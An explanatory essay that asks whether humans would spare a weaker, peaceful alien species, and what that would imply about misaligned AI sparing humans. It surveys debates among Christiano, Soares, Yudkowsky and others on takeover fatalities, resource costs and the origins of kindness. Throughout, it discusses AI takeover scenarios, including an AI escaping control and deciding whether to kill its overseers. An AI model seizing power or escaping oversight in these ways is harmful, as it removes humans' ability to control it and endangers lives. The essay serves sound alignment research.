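# Would humans spare an intelligent alien species, and what would that show about the values of other minds?

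## The question and what could follow from it

In this thought experiment about how the strong treat the weak, humans find another intelligent species, bear it no grudge, and could destroy it at little risk to themselves. Whether they would let it live is of some interest as a test of human morals. Many of those who argue about the question also want to know whether human restraint would give any reason to expect aliens, or artificial minds, to spare humans if humans were the weaker side.

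Writers on extraterrestrial contact have mainly worried about what aliens would do to humans. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) trace this theme in fiction back at least to H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898). They consider scenarios in which aliens help humans, make no difference to them, or harm them on purpose or by accident. For brevity, they leave out what humans might do to the aliens, but they recommend it as a subject for later work.

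The question also arises in research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what their makers intend. In the first essay of his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives what he considers the shortest case for worrying about AI, which is that machines more capable than people would be like a second advanced species on Earth, and sharing a planet with such a species is frightening. He grants that this argument is far from airtight. People who make it often compare AI to aliens on their way to Earth, and Carlsmith notes that the comparison fails in an obvious way, because humans get to build the AI.

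The comparison matters to these researchers because it bears on whether an AI takeover would kill everyone or only end human control. The online essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly estimates that if AI systems with the wrong goals took over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be around 25%. These are one writer's guesses and are not based on data. They leave room for survival because the AIs might care about humans at least a bit, or some other powerful party might pay them to keep humans alive.

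### The thought experiment and its conditions

The aliens are intelligent, in that they make plans, want things, and could in principle tell humans what they want. They share no ancestor with anything on Earth, and humans may find their ways repugnant or incomprehensible. They are weaker than humans, who could wipe them out at little risk. They neither attack humans nor plan to. Dropping any of these conditions changes which motives could explain what humans do.

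If the aliens were not intelligent, the case would be like that of people and animals, where the record is mixed. Nate Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that the number of horses fell dramatically once people had cars. The horses that remain are there because some humans enjoy having them around. But enjoying horses is different from giving weight to what they want, and an intelligent species could point this out.

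If the aliens were not strange, sparing them would show little beyond what people already do for one another. Some kinds of strangeness matter more than others. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith imagines a civilisation of peaceful beings who do not suffer, have very little happiness, and spend everything they have on paperclips. He thinks a human who woke up among them should mostly leave them alone. He contrasts them with the aliens in *Three Worlds Collide*, a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field. Those aliens eat their own conscious, suffering children, and the humans who meet them decide to intervene by force. Carlsmith observes that when Yudkowsky wants a human to feel tempted to take over an alien world, he makes the aliens cruel, never merely wasteful. So aliens that are harmless to humans could still give them a moral motive to attack.

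If the aliens were not weaker than humans, sparing them would not be evidence of human values, since prudence alone could explain it. Their weakness is also the assumption that departs furthest from any likely encounter. Baum and colleagues point out that humans have had radio for only about a century, and that a society able to cross or signal across interstellar space has almost certainly advanced further than humans have. In a real encounter, humans would probably be the weaker species.

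The aliens would also have to stay weak. Soares argues that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) would kill humans even if they posed no threat to it today, partly because people who have built one such machine could build another, which might be a serious rival. A young alien civilisation raises the same problem for humans. Humans would have nothing to fear from sparing aliens who could never catch up, but if the aliens might do so in a thousand years, a cautious person could want to wipe them out while that is still easy.

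The question assumes that the aliens are not hostile, because otherwise it becomes a question of self-defence. Even Carlsmith, who argues for very wide tolerance, allows killing an attacker when this is necessary and proportionate. The case is harder if the aliens are peaceful but humans cannot tell. This could lead to a Hobbesian trap, in which two parties who would both prefer peace attack because each fears the other will strike first.

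This leaves open how much humans would gain by killing the aliens. The aliens might control the only supply of something humans badly need, or they might occupy just one planet among billions. In the discussion under Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing humanity could increase an AI's resources by roughly one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He argues that when the gain is that small, even a tiny preference for or against the weaker party would decide what happens to it.

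### What counts as sparing

A government could exterminate an alien species deliberately, by sending a fleet to burn its planet, or perhaps without ever wishing it harm, by enclosing its star to collect the light. Soares makes this argument about an AI that is indifferent to people. The AI need not want anyone's body for fuel to kill them, because the Earth freezes if it takes the sun's energy. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point to aliens in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (2025), an AI spreads outwards at close to the speed of light and tears apart stars for their energy, including stars that young alien civilisations orbit.

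Extermination can be deliberate, which requires somebody to decide on it out of hatred, fear or policy, but it can also happen because nobody with a say cares enough to stop it. So even if humans would never set out to kill a peaceful species, they might not care enough to prevent its extermination.

Humans could also treat the aliens in many ways that fall between killing them and leaving them in peace. The zoo hypothesis describes a mild one. Baum and colleagues discuss it as one explanation of why humans have never seen any aliens. Under this hypothesis, aliens exist but treat Earth as a wildlife preserve, watching without disturbing it. A more harmful possibility is what Peter Turchin, who studies the dynamics of human history, calls ethnocide, the destruction of a culture, which need not involve killing its people. He asks what aliens who held all life sacred would do if they found some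 human customs morally repugnant.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025). They suggest that an AI with something like a conservationist impulse might keep a version of humanity edited to its own taste. They compare it to people who love nature but would still alter the mosquitoes that kill children if they could.

People disagree about whether that would count as survival. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares says he would not count humans as spared if the AI replaced them with an optimised imitation. Someone with a looser standard could expect the same events and say that humanity survived. The prediction that humans would spare the aliens is also much safer if putting them on a reservation or forcing them to reform their customs counts as sparing them.

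### What humans would do and what they ought to do

Carlsmith writes that humans are nicer than a paperclip-making AI to agents with different values, then corrects himself to say that they at least should be. Most of his essay defends the second claim. He wants people to be the sort of agents that aliens would not need to fear if the aliens discovered they were about to create humans. One can hold this ideal while expecting humans to fall well short of it.

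Drawing conclusions about other minds from the human case requires a claim about how humans would actually behave. Even if a sound argument showed that extermination is wrong, that would not protect the aliens unless the wrongness also influenced the humans sent to attack them. Humans might also spare the aliens because attacking them would take too many resources, which would reveal little about human morals.

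Humans do not act as one, which makes it hard to say what "humans would" do. Baum and colleagues cite the variety of human abilities, ethical views and nationalities as evidence that an alien population could be just as mixed. Even if nearly everyone on Earth were appalled at the idea of killing the aliens, a single state or company with the right ships might still do it. Predicting whether humans would spare them therefore depends partly on predicting who would hold the weapons and whether anyone could restrain whoever holds the weapons.

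### From humans to other minds

Spelled out, the inference runs as follows.

1. Humans would spare a non-hostile alien species that they could safely destroy.
2. Something about humans, or about their situation, makes them do so.
3. Other powerful minds would have that same something.
4. So those minds would spare humans.

Arguments tend to focus on the first step, but the third matters more. An exchange that Carlsmith reports shows that someone can grant the first without granting the third. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine himself inside a computer that belonged to extremely slow-moving aliens, whose society practised an equivalent of factory farming, and asked whether he would slaughter them all on his way out. Yudkowsky supposed that Fridman would not, since he is presumably nice, and Fridman eventually agreed. Yudkowsky therefore accepted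 that at least one human would show restraint, but he denies that this carries over to other minds. He attributes niceness to contingent facts about humans, or at most about evolved creatures, and does not expect it to appear by default in AI in any form that people would like.

What we can infer about other minds then depends on what the "something" in the second step is. If humans would spare the aliens because they feared revenge from a third party, any mind in the same position would have the same reason, whatever it was like inside. If they would do so out of a sympathy that began with caring for helpless infants, the inference applies only to minds with a comparable source of sympathy. If they would do so because they had understood a moral truth, the inference might apply to every mind capable of understanding it.

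If humans destroyed a peaceful, intelligent alien species, that would prove that intelligence and civilisation do not guarantee mercy, but other minds might still be merciful.

Two minds can resemble each other through common descent, because they share ancestors, or through common process, because similar pressures shaped them separately. A trait found in both humans and chimpanzees may have evolved once, in an ancestor of both. Humans and octopuses both have eyes with a lens and a retina, but their last common ancestor had at most simple light-sensitive patches, so these eyes evolved separately. Aliens would share only the process with humans, so any hope that they would show human-like restraint has to rest on the idea that natural selection tends to produce it in social, intelligent creatures.

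Turchin uses the same premise to reach the opposite conclusion. Most humans are reluctant to kill other humans, he argues, and in war they overcome this by persuading themselves that a culturally distant enemy is not really human. Extraterrestrials are not human to begin with, so nobody would need such persuasion, and aliens who evolved under similar pressures would have no qualms about exterminating people. The argument also counts against the first step, since it applies equally to humans looking at aliens. But it treats warfare as the typical product of selection, which also produced parental care and friendship. A shared evolutionary process supports neither conclusion until someone shows which of these products extends to strangers.

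Artificial minds arguably have neither link. They have no biological ancestors, and their makers train them, whereas natural selection shaped humans and would have shaped aliens. But artificial minds have a connection to people that no alien could have, because people build them largely from human writing.

### Goals and intelligence

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants only as a means. A man who takes driving lessons to visit his grandchildren values the lessons instrumentally and the grandchildren terminally; if they moved in next door, he would cancel the lessons. Similarly, humans who spared aliens to study their chemistry would lose that reason to spare them once the studies were complete.

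Instrumental reasons can still be strong. The essay *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that a superintelligent AI with no concern for people could still rationally preserve them if it saw a real chance that future observers existed, such as aliens or the operators of a simulation. The boundary between instrumental value and what is valued for its own sake can also shift over time. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in humans, strategies that were once useful for something else have become mixed with what people want for its own sake.

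According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A mind could be brilliant at physics and engineering and want only paperclips, and greater intelligence would only help it get more of them. If the thesis is true, a species' ability to travel between stars is not enough to show that it has outgrown cruelty. Kindness could still be common among intelligent species, because the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones evolution or engineers are likely to produce.

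Carlsmith adds that values and power may be less independent than values and intelligence. Tolerant societies attract talented people and waste less on conflict, and he thinks this advantage helps explain why humans came to value tolerance for its own sake. Whether the advantage would last in a world with far more powerful minds is uncertain.

The question has five competing answers. The first uses Christiano's definition of kindness, which is the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping existing weaker agents get what they want. By this definition, a tiny amount of kindness may be enough to save the aliens, because sparing them would take so few resources. Sceptics reply that human kindness came from a long run of historical accidents that other minds are unlikely to repeat. A third view is that the decision would depend on fear, because even a peaceful species cannot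 prove that it will stay peaceful. Others expect it to depend on resources, trade and law, and think that bargaining with the weak, or keeping away from them, will usually take the strong fewer resources than destroying them. Some philosophers hold that moral reasons bind any thinking being, so a mind able to reach another civilisation could also see why it must not wipe that civilisation out.

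## The view that a little concern for weaker beings is enough

Paul Christiano made this case in 2023, in replies to Nate Soares, who had argued that an AI indifferent to people would kill them for the energy and matter they live on. Christiano agrees that a truly indifferent AI might do that, but he doubts that minds are likely to be so indifferent, citing how humans treat creatures that cannot fight back.

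Christiano's example is cows. As with horses, people may enjoy having them around, but he thinks people also care slightly that actual cows get what they want. People do slaughter cows in enormous numbers, but he answers that they do it because they gain something from it, and that they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. His argument only requires that human concern for cows be greater than zero, though it may be weaker than the desire to eat beef.

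He also thinks it safe to say that humans would together devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting what weak agents want, with cows getting only a small part of that. This is a judgement about human character, and he cites no spending figures.

### Kindness as a share of resources

Christiano calls this concern kindness, for want of a better word, and measures it by the share of resources an agent devotes to it. One could also measure it by how heavily the agent weighs it against its other aims or, if the agent's mind works like a group of parties with different aims, by the fraction of the parties that are kind.

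Kindness in this sense applies only to weak agents that already exist, so a civilisation that removed an existing species to fill the galaxy with happy creatures of its own design would lack it. The stronger agent need not feel sympathy, and Christiano deliberately avoids tying the idea to whether the weaker beings are sentient. Soares preferred the word "pseudokindness" because he thought the ordinary word had too many other associations.

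Christiano asks only about levels of kindness at which a species would make a trivial effort for a weaker one but no large sacrifice. He says he is not discussing whether aliens would be very kind. If humans would give up at most a millionth of their wealth to save the aliens, they would let them die whenever saving them took a thousandth. So someone can hold this view and still think badly of human nature, provided that sparing the aliens takes few enough resources.

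### What sparing a species would cost

World output is roughly 100 trillion dollars a year, so a trillionth of it is about 100 dollars a year for all of humanity. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that most human societies would willingly spend far more than that on many aims, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods whom people are fairly sure do not exist. A billionth of world output is 100,000 dollars a year, and a millionth is 100 million dollars, or a little over one cent per person.

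By sparing a weaker species, a species that wanted everything it could reach would lose the matter and energy of the place where the weaker one lives, and it might also lose time.

Humans would give up almost nothing by leaving the aliens their own star. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates the size of the affectable universe, the region that anything leaving Earth today could ever reach or influence. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars, so the aliens' star would be at most one part in 10²¹ of the total. Even if humans could never leave their own galaxy, the star would be about one part in 100 billion of what they could use.

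Time matters more. Soares argued that extra energy would let an AI develop and travel faster, and so reach more galaxies before they slipped away for good. The expansion of space is speeding up, and galaxies near the edge of the affectable universe are constantly passing out of reach. Ord gives the region a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume varies with the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

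3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1 part in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. A month's delay then loses about one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy. He finds nearly the same proportions for ships travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster, so a slower civilisation would have no greater reason to hurry. He warns that this assumes the standard model of cosmology, so these limits may not apply if the expansion of space does not keep accelerating.

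An AI that industrialised Earth as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many people as a by-product. Christiano considers this a more plausible danger than the AI enclosing the sun, and guesses that keeping the planet liveable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. The delay shrinks to hours or days if AI develops as fast as Soares's side expects. Another participant in the debate also estimated about a month, reasoning that the AI could build with material from the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids, where low gravity makes launching easy.

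Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave similar figures in September 2025. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and would reduce the AIs' eventual resources by well under a billionth. At Ord's rate, even a full year's delay would reduce them by only a fifth of a billionth, which supports Greenblatt's estimate. Greenblatt adds that an AI could give up even less by destroying the biosphere and keeping people in shelters, or by scanning their brains and running the minds on computers. The last option might use about a trillionth of the AIs' eventual resources.

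| What the stronger species gives up | Share of what it could reach | The same share of a year's world output |
|---|---|---|
| A year's delay | 1 in 5 billion | 20,000 dollars |
| A month's delay | 1 in 60 billion | 1,700 dollars |
| Keeping only the scanned minds | about 1 in a trillion | 100 dollars |
| One star | at most 1 in 10²¹ | a hundred-thousandth of a cent |

Soares also pointed out that living things can be burned as fuel. He estimated from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere would release about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day. If that held across the Earth's surface, burning everything alive would yield as much energy as the sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second, because the planet intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. That energy could still matter to a new AI with little else to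 burn, but Christiano calls it a rounding error.

Humans could more easily spare aliens they found around another star than an AI on Earth could spare humans. The AI would begin its expansion on the planet where people live, so it would have to slow down to spare them. The humans would have begun elsewhere and could go around the aliens' star. They would give up that star but would not be delayed.

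These calculations assume that the strong have plenty of resources besides those the weak live on. If humans had one planet and the aliens had the only other one within reach, sparing them would mean giving up half of everything. Humans who were willing to give up only a millionth of their resources would not do it.

### Why tiny preferences then decide the matter

Suppose that killing the weaker species would gain the stronger one a share *c* of its total resources, and that the stronger one would give up a share *k* to keep the weaker one alive. The stronger species spares the weaker one if *k* is greater than *c*. If *c* is one in 60 billion, a species willing to give up one millionth of its resources would spare the weaker one, and would still do so if *c* were tens of thousands of times larger. But *k* can also be negative, meaning that the stronger species would give up resources to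 be rid of the weaker one. It would then kill the weaker species even if it gained no resources by doing so.

The exact amount of resources needed to spare weaker beings therefore changes the outcome only for minds whose *k* lies between zero and one in 60 billion. For any other mind, the outcome depends only on whether it wishes those beings well, wishes them harm, or is indifferent. This is why Christiano told Soares that adding up the energy in the biosphere misses the point. Soares replied that he had only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do, and that he had given elsewhere his reasons for expecting indifference.

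Even so, a preference can be too small, as one sceptical comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* unintentionally shows. The commenter imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each living person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, as many as it would gain by using 8 million stars itself. The commenter thinks such an AI is very unlikely, but supposes that it would slow its expansion to save people and would give them only what they needed to live.

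On Ord's figures, a month's delay loses more than 16 billion stars, so an AI willing to give up 8 million stars to spare a weaker species would wait only about twenty minutes. Such an AI would leave a distant species its star but would kill the species it lived among if sparing them took a month.

The imagined AI has a fixed amount of concern, but Christiano defines kindness as a share of one's resources, and a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as its owner gets richer. People who spent a millionth of one planet's output, or 100 million dollars, on weak creatures might still spend a millionth if they owned a billion galaxies, or they might still spend only 100 million dollars. Christiano's comparison of human kindness with the resources needed to spare a species works only if human concern grows at least roughly in proportion to human wealth.

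### From humans to other minds

Christiano argues that other minds are likely to have some kindness too, starting from the fact that humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed. He reads Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that an AI would have less than a trillionth of kindness, and he estimates that humans have at least a million times that. He thinks anyone so confident should explain what makes humans so unusual.

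Christiano argues that natural selection need not eliminate concern for creatures that cannot return the favour, because the pressure against very small amounts of kindness is trivial. An animal that spent a millionth of its effort on helpless strangers might leave a millionth fewer offspring, and luck would affect the number far more than that. But by the same reasoning, selection would not directly favour such a small amount of kindness either. If it exists, it comes from how minds happen to grow or learn, and Christiano says he has no idea under what conditions evolved life would have it.

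He does think that untidy minds are more likely to have it than tidy ones. A mind that wants a single thing is kind only if that thing happens to be kind. Human preferences are a jumble that varies between people and within each person, and a jumble gives kindness many chances to get in. Say that each separate strand of a mind's preferences has one chance in a thousand of including some care for the weak. If a mind has *n* strands that vary independently, the chance that at least one is kind is

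1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 10% for a hundred strands and 63% for a thousand. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on independence. If the strands all come from the same upbringing or the same training, they may all lack kindness together, and a thousand of them would be little better than one.

The same jumble of values could also include malice. One person in the discussion asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness would not also have a trillionth of pleasure in its enemies' suffering, or in exercising arbitrary power. Christiano accepts that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. But he thinks spite is much less likely in trained AI than in humans, because he sees nothing an AI would gain from it during training. This argument is less reassuring about aliens, who may have evolved among rivals as humans did.

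### Whether one case proves anything

Humans are a single example, and they are also the ones judging it. Christiano's critics compare this to shooting at the side of a barn and then painting a target around the bullet hole. Every evolved species might pick one of its own quirks and decide that intelligent beings in general must share it.

Christiano agrees that this complaint would be fair if someone argued that AIs will like art because humans do, since humans think to ask about art only because they like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI, whether cruel or kind, would be equally anxious to know whether the AI would spare it, so humans did not choose the question to suit themselves.

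I think he is right about this, but a single case can prove only so much. The human case is strong evidence against the idea that kindness is vanishingly rare, because if only one kind of mind in a million had any, we would be very unlikely to find it in the first one we examined. It barely helps to decide between one in two and one in ten, since neither would make the finding a great coincidence.

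Christiano's conclusions are modest enough to fit this. Soares paraphrased him as starting from roughly even odds and allowing that the peculiarities of human history might lower them to 10%, but not to 0.1%. Christiano's own estimate for AI is higher. He can see the chance that an AI would care a little falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

We also can't tell from a single case which group of minds humans represent. Humans might be typical of all intelligent beings, only of those that evolved in social groups, or only of those that raise helpless young. The human example fits all three equally well. Christiano reasonably presses Soares to say whether he thinks kindness is rare among aliens, or common among aliens and rare among AIs. Yudkowsky has tried to answer by listing accidents behind human kindness. But even someone without such a list could doubt that a mind with a very different origin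 belongs in the same group as humans.

### Whether kindness is a random target

A mind might want any of an enormous number of things. Alignment researchers often use tiny squiggles, worthless to anyone else, to stand for the pointless goals an AI might end up with. If kindness is just one of the things a mind might want, it should make up far less than a trillionth of a typical mind's preferences.

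Christiano's main answer is that humans, the only minds anyone can check, give more than a millionth of their concern to weaker beings, so such kindness is evidently not that rare. This relies on the human case again, so it won't persuade anyone who has already rejected that case.

He has a better answer, which does not depend on humans being kind. An AI would have to think about the civilisation that created it, because it would have dealt with that civilisation and might at first have seen it as an important actor. It would not have to think about squiggles. A mind seems more likely to form preferences about things it has to deal with, although those preferences could be hostile. This argument is weaker for two species that first met when one was already far stronger, since the stronger species would have formed its values without knowing about the other.

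Soares makes a narrower form of the objection. He accepts that a mind might come to care about what weak agents want, but he thinks there are many ways to care about this and few would turn out well for the weak. An AI might grant people's wishes exactly as stated, and only the most careful people would survive their own wishes. He says it is not even obvious what satisfying a baby's preferences would mean, or whether the baby should be allowed to age.

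Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guesses that if humans met a young alien species and could grant its desires, leave it alone, or teach it the meaning of friendship, they would teach it friendship. He says he might pay five dollars to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same five dollars could instead set them on a path to becoming creatures that understood friendship.

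Christiano replies by imagining the aliens talking among themselves before the humans arrive. One says the humans would gain nothing from murdering the aliens and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice, so perhaps they will let the aliens get on with their lives. Another is sure the humans will have strong opinions about alien society and will transform it in a way as bad as murder. Christiano agrees with the first. He thinks that if ordinary people were trying to help and saw that the aliens hated the help, they would try something else.

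Another participant added that people who feared getting it wrong could always leave the aliens alone. Leaving them alone also takes the least effort, so people would need very little kindness to choose it. But that option would not protect the aliens from humans who were sure they knew best, like those in Soares's example of friendship. By the end of the exchange, Soares had shifted a little and was more inclined to think that an AI with the wrong goals would keep people around and warp them to its liking than that it would kill them.

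### What a small concern cannot prevent

Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He objects only to the claim that they would almost certainly die because the AI did not care about them, and he lists three other causes that he considers more likely than pure indifference.

He thinks conflict among the strong is the most likely reason they would destroy weaker beings despite caring a little about them. A civilisation as a whole gains almost nothing by moving a few days faster, but one side in a war can gain a much larger share of the available resources. If two human powers were racing for the aliens' star system, each might be willing to spend a millionth of its wealth on the aliens and still destroy them, because holding back could mean losing everything to the other.

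An AI might also kill people because it was too weak to be sure of winning. It might carry out deadly threats to make people back down, or have no other way to make certain that they were harmless. Once it was very powerful, guarding against them would take almost none of its resources.

The remaining cause is that the strong may want something that conflicts with the survival of the weak. They may dislike the weak, want that particular planet, or be in a hurry. Ord's figures measure a delay by the number of galaxies lost, but an impatient agent also places less value on a galaxy it reaches later. If it discounts the future by just 1% a year, a month's delay reduces the value of what it gains by about one part in 1,200, which is some 800 times the loss that an agent with a kindness of one millionth would accept. People often discount the future more steeply than that. Christiano notes that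 even a hurried AI might be able to spare people while giving up less, for example by freezing them and reviving them later.

Greenblatt raises the more ordinary problem that a mind could have the right preference and never act on it. He observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing extremely small aims that have little to do with their main work, however few resources those aims would take. He thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion might do better. Humans expanding through the galaxy could sincerely want to spare any aliens they found and still assign nobody to check a star for inhabitants before construction began.

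## The view that human kindness is an accident of history

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that many humans would spare the aliens, but they disagree with Christiano about what this would show. They think human kindness came from a series of accidents, some in the evolution of apes and some in the history of a few societies, and that a species with a different past would probably lack it.

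In an example Yudkowsky gave on episode 368 of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2023), a man trapped in a computer belonging to slow aliens is in the position of an AI escaping human control. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky tried to tempt Fridman by calling the takeover "world optimization" and pointing to the suffering Fridman could end, such as the aliens' wars.

Fridman still agreed that he would not kill them all. This is more restraint than Christiano's argument needs, since a prisoner who leaves his jailers alive runs a real risk. But Fridman was answering a hypothetical question in public, so he gave up nothing by saying he would be merciful.

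Carlsmith thinks a nice person would hold back from killing the aliens because nice people respond directly to what others want. The aliens don't want to die, and for a nice person that is already a reason not to kill them, though stronger reasons could outweigh it. A mind that only wanted to fill the universe with its favourite stuff would have no such reason, even if the stuff were pure happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain how humans came to respond directly to what others want.

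### The causes of human kindness

Yudkowsky has listed the causes of human kindness in several places. He and Soares give a long account in *Human Values Are Contingent* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book. The account begins with the way people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his own toe.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early hominids needed to predict one another, to tell friends from those about to betray them. Brains are too complicated to predict from scratch, but every hominid had a similar brain of its own to use as a model. It could imagine having another's wants and knowledge, and see what it would then be inclined to do. This pretence affected its own feelings, so imagining someone else's pain became a little painful. They admit that this account is simplified and that the roots of empathy may be much older than primates.

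If this view is right, human sympathy should be weakest towards aliens like those in the thought experiment, because imagining a sore toe doesn't tell us what hurts a creature without toes. But the aliens could explain what hurts them, and people can feel for someone whose suffering they know only from a description.

Early humans also depended on allies and on trading favours. A creature could do this by calculation, helping others whenever it expected to get more back. Yudkowsky and Soares think our ancestors needed allies before they could reason well enough for that, and came to feel friendship instead. That feeling can outlast the prospect of repayment, as when people go on caring for a dying friend.

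Imprecise tracking of kinship had a similar effect on human feelings about relatives. Natural selection favours helping relatives in proportion to the genes they share, which is about a half for a full sibling and an eighth for a first cousin. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups, and whose instincts follow those fractions. Such aliens might form alliances only through shared genes or explicit agreements. Humans could not track relatedness so exactly, and their love for family, friends and mates broadened into a goodwill they can feel towards anyone.

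It also mattered who was nearby, because if the people someone met each day were mostly allies, a simple tendency to be nice to whoever was around would usually help the right people. Aliens organised like ants might never need this tendency, because ant workers are far more closely related to their queen than the members of a human organisation of that size are to one another. Yudkowsky and Soares think this gives some support to science fiction's habit of portraying merciless aliens as giant insects.

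Christiano doubts that confusion about who is who can explain much of human kindness. Humans can easily tell relatives from strangers, and the powerful from the helpless, yet they care a little about all of them. People who want to save whales know that whales are not their relatives. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the confusion happened while the feelings were evolving, and that learning to tell these groups apart does not make a feeling go away.

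Religion is the most recent cause on the list. Yudkowsky and Soares think history shows that people's turn against slavery depended on the path their culture took, though they would like to believe otherwise. They give much of the credit to the Christian belief that God made all human beings and that all are equal in the eyes of Heaven. Christians who believed this felt obliged to send missionaries to distant peoples, which spread the belief further. A belief in moral truth can have a similar effect, because someone who thinks morality is a matter of fact may feel bound by a conclusion he dislikes, such as that his slaves are his equals.

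Christian belief seems the weakest of the historical explanations for human kindness. Christians kept slaves for many centuries, so their belief was not enough by itself to make them care about everyone. Other cultures also developed wide concern for others. Mozi taught impartial care for all people in China in the fifth century BC, and early Buddhists extended compassion to animals. All these people had human brains, so we can learn little about aliens from them, but their examples suggest that humans did not need one particular religion to develop such concern.

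The religious explanation also makes it less certain that humans would spare the aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has really tested whether a society can keep valuing everyone for a century or two without a religion its people deeply believe in. If it can't, the humans who eventually find the aliens may not spare them.

Finally, natural selection had little time to act on humans after they became clever. A clever animal can work out who will repay it, so any warmth it feels towards others is wasted effort, and selection should remove that warmth over enough generations. Christiano finds this argument compelling if kindness is a real disadvantage.

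How quickly selection would remove kindness depends on how large the disadvantage is. Suppose that the kind members of a species leave one millionth fewer offspring than the rest. The ratio of kind to unkind members then shrinks by a millionth in each generation, and the time it takes to halve is

ln 2 ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 693,000 generations

If kind members of a population left a millionth fewer offspring than the others, the ratio of kind to unkind members would take about 690,000 generations to halve, or 17 million years at 25 years per generation. If they left 1% fewer, it would halve in about 69 generations, or 1,700 years. So the short time since humans became clever may help explain why some people make large sacrifices for strangers, but it isn't needed to explain why humans would give up a millionth of their resources.

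### How rare kindness might be

Soares had already argued in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that other traits could have served the same purpose as kindness for early humans. He thinks the human form of kindness depends on many details of the ancestral environment and of the brain, which is made of slow neurons and has little energy to spare. In his view, if those details had been different, the result would probably not be what humans call nice.

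Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with a robot arm. Someone who had studied only living arms might expect every arm to need soft skin and a blood supply. A robot arm needs neither, because the reasons for skin and blood come from how living bodies grow. Likewise, an alien society would need something to hold it together, but that might not be sympathy.

A reader of *Niceness is unnatural* replied that the history no longer matters once we know how human minds work, since engineers could copy the design without slow neurons or DNA. The same reasoning gives some hope about aliens, who might have evolved a similar design by a different route. But engineers would be trying to copy human kindness, whereas an alien species would have evolved without that goal.

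People may misjudge how likely such a coincidence is because they tend to give imagined aliens human motives. In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), stars begin to flicker, and one character warns that nobody knows whether this is a message or whether any senders have humanlike motives. Soares complains in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022) that the aliens in almost all science fiction are humans in costume.

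Soares thinks empathy partly explains why people expect intelligent minds to be conscious. People understand other minds by using their own, so when they picture something clever enough to steer the world, they feel that it must have experiences like theirs. His point is about consciousness, but the same habit, which helped make humans kind, could also lead them to expect too much kindness from other minds.

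Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be "only saddened, not shocked" to find that just 1% of alien species cared about outsiders such as humans. They would find a figure that low believable, but they don't offer it as their best guess. The 5% figure that sometimes comes up in this debate is second-hand. Christiano used it when summarising Yudkowsky's view, and another participant recalled it, with some doubt, as Yudkowsky's own guess.

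Yudkowsky and Soares consider universal kindness far more likely to arise in an alien society than to appear by itself in an AI. Christiano understood Yudkowsky to think its chance in AI was roughly zero. Yudkowsky and Soares also advise anyone who believes that evolution must lead to kindness everywhere to explain the theory to an evolutionary biologist with a reputation for quiet competence and listen to the reply.

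### Caring about aliens as a human value

Soares expects little kindness from aliens, but he writes warmly about them. He wants humans to meet minds that are nothing like theirs, and he calls this outlook cosmopolitan. But he thinks cosmopolitanism is itself a human value. The wish that no species came first, like a citizen's wish that no nation did, still comes from a human brain.

Soares imagines ant-people who would gladly kill humans and lay eggs in their corpses, and who hold back only because humans can enforce a treaty. He would still want humans to treat the ants fairly and kindly, and he admits he would find them rather charming, though they would feel nothing of the sort in return. Soares sees humans' willingness to be kind without receiving kindness as a sign that the kindness comes from humans and is not a universal law.

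People can value other minds and still object to what they do. If the ant-people were about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a weaker species living in their territory, Soares would want humans to bargain for the Fuzzies' lives, since war would waste more than trade. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a paradox of tolerance on a cosmic scale, in which people who want a universe full of different minds can't hand it over to a mind that would get rid of the others. They believe most possible minds do not value such variety.

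Soares expects that our distant descendants would not be cruel even to aliens who could not fight back, because people have extended their concern to more others as they gained power and knowledge. He is less hopeful about how aliens would treat humans. He tentatively guesses that many species would be grudging trade partners who would kill humans if humans were weaker, and that a smaller number would be friendly.

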